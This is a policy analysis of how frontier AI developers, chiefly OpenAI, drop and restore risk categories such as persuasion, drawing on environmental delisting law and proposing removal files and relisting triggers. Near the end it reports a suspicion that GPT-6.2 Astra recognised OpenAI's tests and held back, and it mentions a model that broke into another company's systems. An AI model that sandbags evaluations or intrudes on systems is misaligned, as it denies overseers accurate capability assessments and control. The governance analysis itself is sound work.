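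This rule doesn't work for a slow decline in public trust, because the harm doesn't happen in any particular year, so p has no clear meaning. The rule also gives poor guidance about harms as large as human extinction, because almost any probability above zero would justify tracking them. A developer that wants a finite list needs another filter for these, such as OpenAI's requirement of a plausible causal pathway.

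Developers also haven't published the figures the rule needs. Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies state their risk tolerance, the maximum risk they are willing to accept, as a probability and a severity. Their example is less than a 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year. All twelve companies scored zero on stating a fully quantitative tolerance, so an outsider checking a removal against this rule would have to guess every number in it.

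### Two legal tests for removal

American environmental law has dealt with the same problem for decades without calculating break-even probabilities. The Clean Air Act lists hazardous air pollutants, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets emission standards for the industries that release them. According to EPA, any person may petition it to add or delete a substance, and it must decide on a petition to delete within 18 months of receiving a complete one. By statute, petitioners must support their request with adequate data or other adequate evidence, and the agency may not deny a petition solely because it lacks the resources or time to review it.

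A substance can be added if it is known to cause adverse effects on health or the environment, or "may reasonably be anticipated" to cause them. *Granting Petitions To Add n-Propyl Bromide*, a 2017 EPA notice, applies this test to an industrial solvent. A solvent industry group and New York State's environmental department had asked the agency to list the chemical, and the industry group supplied more data when the agency requested it. After considering the solvent's hazards, its emissions and models of how it disperses in the air, EPA granted the petitions without having to prove that the solvent had already made anyone ill.

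The test for deleting a substance is much harder to meet. It requires adequate data to determine that the substance may not reasonably be anticipated to cause any adverse effects. Whoever wants the deletion has to show this, unless the agency reaches the same conclusion itself. A listed substance therefore stays on the list if the data are missing.

The Endangered Species Act uses the same test in both directions. The Environmental Law Reporter (2001) sets out the five factors that the responsible agencies must consider:

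- destruction of the species' habitat or range
- overuse for commercial, recreational, scientific or educational purposes
- disease or predation
- the inadequacy of existing regulation
- other natural or man-made threats

To remove a species, the agency must find that it is no longer endangered or threatened, judged by the same five factors. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Endangered Species Act 5-Year Reviews*, the agencies must also review every listed species at least every five years and decide whether its status should change.

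The Endangered Species Act adds a safeguard after a species is removed from its list. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Delisting a Species* (2025) explains that the agency must work with the states to monitor a recovered species for at least five years, to see whether it can sustain itself without the Act's protection. Congress added this requirement in 1988. A draft monitoring plan is generally available when the agency proposes delisting, and the agency seeks peer review.

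The fourth factor is especially useful for AI. Even if a species' population is growing, the agency must consider whether other rules would protect it once the Act no longer applied. OpenAI claimed to have this kind of protection when it said that usage rules and investigations would deal with persuasion.

Both laws put the burden of proof for a removal on whoever wants it. OpenAI's framework puts no comparable burden on the company and gives outsiders no right to petition for a category's return. In effect, the company both proposes removals and decides on them, and it has no deadline for answering critics.

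The comparison has limits. A finding about a solvent's toxicity can last much longer than one about a model, because the solvent doesn't change and developers replace their models every few months. Scientists can also count birds more easily than they can count people whose minds a model has changed. A species comes off the list after a known decline and recovery, while a developer usually has to decide about a harm that has never happened on a large scale. Five years of monitoring would span many generations of models, so a developer would do better to set the monitoring period in releases than in years.

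The Clean Air Act's standard would also be too strict for an AI risk list. Hardly any capability could be shown to have no adverse effects, so almost nothing would come off the list. The standard would have kept nuclear risk as a fully tracked category that OpenAI had no way to test properly. The Act's burden of proof is worth copying, but the threshold should be severe harm rather than any harm.

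### How developers justify what they leave out

The best evidence on current practice is the evaluation first released in December 2025 by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each of the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% if the company didn't mention the subject to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

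One criterion is whether a company clearly justifies and documents the risks it excludes. A company can meet this criterion by covering all the main risks in the literature, including persuasion and manipulation. Otherwise, the company needs a strong justification for each omission, based on scientific literature, its own published threat modelling, or the explained reasoning of named outside experts. It earns further credit for saying which untracked risks it might track later and what would have to change.

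The table gives the scores of five leading developers on this criterion and on three others that matter for a removal.

| Developer | Covers the main risks | Justifies exclusions | Proof that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | Uses external auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Meta | 25% | 10% | 25% | 10% |
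| xAI | 50% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

OpenAI scored 50% for justifying exclusions, the highest of the twelve companies, and the median was 10%. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI and Meta credit for publishing criteria for including a risk, but noted that neither explained why the excluded categories did not meet them. OpenAI therefore documented its handling of persuasion better than most companies documented their omissions.

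Cohere, a Canadian developer, did explain that it excluded radiological, nuclear and autonomy risks because studies of their likelihood were methodologically immature. Under the Clean Air Act, by contrast, a lack of good data keeps a substance on the list. The evaluators gave Cohere 10% and noted that it didn't say what would change its decision.

These scores have limitations. Google DeepMind's 10% looks worse than it is because its framework covers all four risk areas the evaluators suggested, so it leaves out less. The evaluators read only the frameworks, so a company could have better reasons in its internal files or system cards. They also judged whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. They scored Anthropic on its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that got 25%.

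### What a removal file should contain

No law or developer requires a written file for removing an AI risk category. The file contents suggested here combine the decision rule, the two statutes, OpenAI's procedures and SaferAI's criteria.

The developer should first state which criterion the risk failed, then apply that criterion to the threat model that came closest to passing. For persuasion, that would mean addressing large-scale fraud as well as elections. A general statement that a category doesn't fit is hard to dispute because readers can't tell which part to challenge.

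The file should also include the data and their limits, including which models the company tested, how hard it tried to bring out their abilities, and the largest effect that the results can't rule out. The company should add its estimates of the probability and size of the loss, the share of the loss that tracking would avert, and the cost of tracking, as ranges if necessary. Gaps in the data should count against removal.

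If OpenAI relies on other measures, it should show that they work. It already has a suitable format in the Safeguards Report, which it compiles when a model reaches a threshold in a tracked category. The report lists the ways the harm could happen, the evidence on how well each safeguard works, the remaining risk, and any notable limitations. OpenAI could have written one for persuasion in April 2025, using its records of banned influence operations.

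Outside experts should review the evidence for removing a category before the decision takes effect, and they should be free to publish what they find. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may ask for independent expert opinions but doesn't have to. In an assessment of twelve companies, none scored above zero for committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently.

Finally, the file needs an expiry date based on the margin in the data. Tracking should resume after that date, or after a large jump in capability if that comes sooner, unless the company renews the file with new results. The expiry date is separate from any triggers that reverse a removal early, and it is there so that testing resumes by default if everyone forgets about the category.

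If removing a category requires a lot of evidence, developers may be slower to add categories, or may quietly narrow them instead of removing them. The company could reduce this problem by requiring more evidence when the possible loss is larger. A few pages might be enough for a risk whose worst case is $50 million, while a risk that could kill thousands of people deserves a full review. Downgrading a category should also require less evidence than removing it, because some of the research continues.

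The table compares OpenAI's two decisions of April 2025 with this list.

| Item | Persuasion (removed) | Nuclear and radiological (downgraded) |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion that failed | Not named | Not named, but the obstacles match "measurable" and "plausible" |
| Data and their limits | Not cited | In a system card, with the limits stated |
| Substitute measures and proof | Names the measures, without evidence that they work | Models refuse weapons requests, and OpenAI tests the refusals |
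| Outside review | None reported | Planned |
| Expiry date | None | None, but periodic review |

The nuclear decision comes reasonably close to meeting this standard, especially since it was only a downgrade. Its main weakness is that OpenAI made the change before the consultation that could have tested its reasoning. Committing to a date for reporting the consultation's outcome would have mostly fixed this.

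The persuasion decision falls well short, though OpenAI could have filled several of the gaps at the time. It had the GPT-4o experiments with human participants, a year of threat reports and people who understood both, but it had no estimate that combined the experimental results with the reports. Suppose the evidence couldn't exclude a 10% chance of the hypothetical $20 billion fraud wave in a given year. Tracking at $2 million a year would then pay for itself if it averted one thousandth of the loss.

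To defend the removal on these numbers, OpenAI would have had to argue that tracking would prevent almost no harm, perhaps because scammers would switch to another company's model. That may be true, and outsiders could have checked it.

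## How a removed category comes back

A removal can be reasonable when a developer makes it and become a mistake with the next model. An expiry date eventually forces the developer to reconsider, and a relisting trigger, meaning an event or result named in advance that requires a review, could do so sooner. OpenAI named no trigger when it dropped persuasion in April 2025. Thirteen months later, it listed the risk again in a document written to comply with new rules in California and the European Union, but it didn't commit to testing for persuasion before release.

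### What the review clauses promise

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to review its tracked categories "periodically or when we learn significant new information". It also reviews research categories periodically, but persuasion is in neither group. Someone could read the first promise as covering the whole list, and then a large experiment on persuasion might count as significant new information. But OpenAI doesn't define "significant", and a review that changes nothing may leave no public record.

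OpenAI did say that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical threshold, though this had nothing to do with persuasion. But when it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, it was still rewriting the framework and linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI hadn't promised to finish by then, and Astra may have reached the threshold sooner than anyone planned. Still, the update wasn't ready because OpenAI had set no deadline and made nobody responsible for it.

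Google DeepMind keeps manipulation on its list, so it has regular occasions to think about the risk. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company published versions in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, about one every eight months. The latest version also introduces "material capability change assessments" to help the company decide whether a new version of a model has gained meaningful abilities. A risk that isn't on the list gets no such routine check. Frequent revision can also make a removal easier to miss, and the April 2026 update was the only one DeepMind published without a press release.

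Anthropic revises its policy even more often, and went from version 3.0 to 3.3 between February and May 2026. It has promised to publish Risk Reports and, under certain conditions, to seek outside review of them, so an outsider might point out a missing risk. But in version 3.0 Anthropic dropped its list of poorly understood capabilities, which would have been a natural place to keep a risk that had lost its threshold.

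### Harmful manipulation in the legal document

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI put the risk back on a list when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers four "systemic" risks: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. This covers most of the old persuasion category, but OpenAI doesn't mention scams.

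OpenAI says it wrote the document to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and doesn't attribute the change to an experiment or an incident. It doesn't say which one led it to add manipulation, but the European code is more likely, because the document addresses "catastrophic" risks for California and "systemic" risks for Europe, and OpenAI describes manipulation as new "as a systemic risk area". OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes risks of more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars in property damage or losses, from a single incident. Anthropic uses similar figures for regulatory compliance. A cyberattack or a released pathogen easily fits that description, but a campaign that shifts opinions over several months isn't much like a single incident.

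The billion-dollar figure is also at least two hundred times lower than the threshold OpenAI referred to when it removed persuasion from the list. The new figure could cover a large fraud if regulators treated many connected scams as one incident.

Nuclear and radiological risk returned at the same time because they are part of CBRN. But OpenAI repeats its April 2025 reasons for not tracking them, and the two higher tiers in the CBRN section concern biological and chemical threats, so nuclear risk has come back mostly in name.

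### How little the relisting requires

OpenAI describes three risk tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, with examples of what a model at each tier could do, but it describes no tiers for harmful manipulation. The section on harmful manipulation is one short paragraph, in which OpenAI writes that "this risk tier" may change substantially, without saying what the tier is.

OpenAI's explanation is that its approach is exploratory because the subject is new. But it also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and it still wrote those down. DeepMind also set an exploratory threshold for manipulation. The more important reason is probably that OpenAI prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

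Manipulation has no tiers, so OpenAI can't apply the document's release procedure to it. Before a release, OpenAI decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable by reviewing the tiers for each category and adding a safety margin. It also says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, and it can't take that precaution for manipulation, which has no threshold. OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm only for the other three risks.

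Whether this satisfies the European code is for regulators to decide. OpenAI says it designed the document to meet baseline legal requirements. In its defence, the company says its risk assessments can draw on outside research, market analyses, expert advice and monitoring after release, as well as on tests of the model. It could therefore write a serious assessment of manipulation from the published experiments and its own threat reports. A regulator who wanted to know whether the relisting has any practical effect could ask to see how OpenAI decided that the manipulation risk from its latest model was acceptable.

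### Legal duties when a list changes

In the new document, OpenAI accepts several duties it didn't have in April 2025. It will present material updates to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for compliance with the EU code. It will publish a change log with justifications within 30 days of an update. At least every 12 months, it will assess whether the document is still adequate, taking into account changes in the law, model capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. If it finds that it hasn't followed the EU code, it will draw up a plan to fix the problem.

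These duties would make it harder to remove a category silently, but they wouldn't have changed much about the persuasion decision, because OpenAI published its one-paragraph explanation along with the new framework. As OpenAI describes the duty, it must give a justification, but there is no standard for how good the justification must be. Only people inside the company, including the Safety Advisory Group, the head of preparedness and the general counsel, can propose an update.

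The duties also don't seem to apply directly to the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it satisfies both sets of rules through the new legal document and will keep using the older framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. If OpenAI dropped a category from the older framework alone, the 30-day rule might not apply. However, OpenAI has to keep the legal document up to date with its actual procedures. The document's highest cyber tier uses almost the same words as the older framework's Critical threshold, so a change to one would probably require a change to the other. Persuasion has no entry in the older framework that could work this way.

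OpenAI said the legal document applies "relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework to specific regulatory obligations. That description doesn't fit manipulation, because the framework has no procedure for it. OpenAI lists manipulation in one document and excludes persuasion from the other. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document, and the GovAI team member who reviewed DeepMind's framework thinks such a separation is unnecessary. But a second list can be useful for a risk that a developer has dropped, because a company may find it harder to remove a risk from a document it needs for legal compliance than from one it wrote voluntarily, at least while the law stays the same.

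The closest thing to a relisting trigger in any of OpenAI's documents is in the section on accepting risk. When OpenAI approves a model, it records why the systemic risks are acceptable and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For manipulation, such a condition could be a published experiment that finds an effect above a certain size. OpenAI commits to documenting these conditions but doesn't say that it will publish them.

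For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI will also update its risk report if it has reason to think the basis for accepting the risk has been seriously undermined. Every six months, it decides whether the report needs an update for its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. A company that doesn't test for manipulation before release may not know whether a model's ability to manipulate people has changed.

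### Tests for emotional reliance

A small part of the old persuasion category, the emotional reliance that OpenAI had seen in influence operations, has come back as a separate test. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, it created two new sets of test conversations, one on mental health and one on emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that a language model grades each reply by checking whether it breaks the company's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

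A year later, OpenAI was still testing for emotional reliance. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate results for users under 18 on six subjects, including emotional reliance, and Astra scored better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on all six. OpenAI trained Astra not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships, and says that it shouldn't encourage dependency at any age. This partly answers Courtney Radsch's concern about children. OpenAI built the tests from especially difficult cases, and warns that the scores don't estimate how often the behaviour they test for occurs in ordinary use.

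These tests measure how a model behaves after OpenAI has trained it to behave well. A capability evaluation would measure how much dependence the model could create if someone wanted it to, which is closer to what a romance scammer would want to know. The tests also grade the model's words without measuring their effect on people, much like the ratings of forum replies that OpenAI used in early 2025. A poor score doesn't count towards any threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

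Tests of a model's ordinary behaviour cover something that the old category largely missed. A lonely person who comes to depend on a chatbot isn't the victim of a campaign, so usage rules don't help and these tests are the right approach. But they don't replace measuring what a manipulator could do with the model.

### The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI could also restore persuasion to the Preparedness Framework itself, in the rewrite it announced on 18 August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI is rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. OpenAI introduced the criteria for listing a risk in April 2025, so it isn't clear whether the rewrite covers them. Constantin reported that outside organisations would help with the revision, which gives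 critics of the decision to drop persuasion a chance to raise it.

OpenAI's later announcements suggest that it has different priorities. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September, describes OpenAI's work on a framework for the evidence it should require before continuing to train its most advanced models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes safety reviews at each stage of development, with an emphasis on sandboxes, monitoring and alignment. These are sensible responses to a model that broke into another company's systems, but they have little to do with persuasion.

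The new version had apparently not come out by late November. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new Preparedness Framework between 7 October and 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and its system card still uses the three tracked categories that OpenAI chose in April 2025. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the ratings as Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical capabilities, and High for AI self-improvement. Neither Axios nor Constantin mentioned persuasion in reporting on the rewrite.

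There is also some doubt about who inside OpenAI would propose restoring a category. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If a category has no tests, scores or scheduled review, its return depends on someone remembering it and having the standing to propose it.

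### Which triggers would have fired

A good trigger fires before a harm becomes widespread, and the company that dropped the risk can't easily prevent it from firing. The table applies seven possible triggers to the experiments, threat reports and framework changes since April 2025. Anyone choosing the triggers' limits today knows how these events turned out, so the comparison benefits from hindsight.

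| Possible trigger for persuasion | Would it have fired? | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| One of its models shifts opinions by 10 points in a conversation | Yes, in 2025: a version of GPT-4o shifted them by 11.8 | Test with weak prompts or too few people |
| AI persuades better than professional human persuaders | Yes, in 2026 | Make the AI write as slowly as a person |
| An influence operation using its models reaches Category 4 | Yes, in February 2026 | Investigate less, or rate reach more cautiously |
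| An operation is proven to have changed an election result | No | Little need, since proof is so hard to get |
| Another leading developer starts tracking the risk | Yes, in September 2025 | Hard to avoid alone |
| A rival's model reaches the rival's own threshold | Not with Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't near DeepMind's alert thresholds | Hard to avoid alone, but the rival can move its threshold |
| Twelve months pass | Yes, in April 2026 | Hold a superficial review |

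Experiments can give the earliest warning because researchers can run them before anyone has been harmed. But the timing depends on which results the company decides to count. A trigger that required AI to beat human persuaders would not have been met until the contests with debaters and canvassers, and one that required most of the effect to last ten months would not have been met even then.

Chance can also push a measured effect over the limit. Suppose a model's true effect is 8 points and the limit is 10. With 500 people per group and a standard deviation of 25 points, a single study has about a 10% chance of measuring 10 points or more. If ten teams each run such a study, there is about a two in three chance that at least one will. The company could require the whole 95% confidence interval to be above 10 points, which would almost eliminate false alarms. But if the true effect were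 12 points, a study with 500 people per group would then meet the requirement only about a quarter of the time, compared with about 72% of the time with 2,000 per group. A trigger based on experiments should therefore specify a minimum sample size as well as an effect.

The company shouldn't be the only one running the experiments. By limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies, it could truthfully report that the AI had no advantage over humans in its tests. The model might also distort a test. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biological tests, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back. That is a guess, and other outside results were mixed, but a trigger that relied on OpenAI's own tests could have missed whatever Sequitur found.

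Triggers based on incidents restore a category later, and sometimes for the wrong reason. Reviewers of one of the Category 4 operations might reasonably have concluded that persuasion tests wouldn't have helped, because the operation depended more on access to news outlets than on the model's arguments. A trigger that required proof that a particular campaign had changed an election's result would be almost useless, because researchers could rarely establish this.

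Triggers based on rivals' actions take little work because another company does the testing. They fail if every company waits for another to go first, so at least one has to keep tracking the risk. A rival's decision to add a category reflects its policy and legal position as well as the evidence. OpenAI has a clause that lets it relax safeguards in response to a rival's release, but no rule requiring it to reconsider a dropped risk in response to a rival's finding.

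A fixed review date depends less on evidence than any other trigger, so a company can't delay it by avoiding research. It also works even if everyone has stopped paying attention. But the review can be superficial, so the company should have to publish the result along with any new data it considered.

A fixed review date and an outside experiment would work well together, because the date covers periods when nobody is doing research and the experiment covers the months between reviews. Neither should restore a category automatically, since companies would then set the limits too high to reach. Each could instead require the company to publish a reply within 30 days, the time OpenAI already allows itself to explain changes to its legal document. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to explain in 2025 why an 11.8-point shift didn't change its decision, and to reply again in April 2026.
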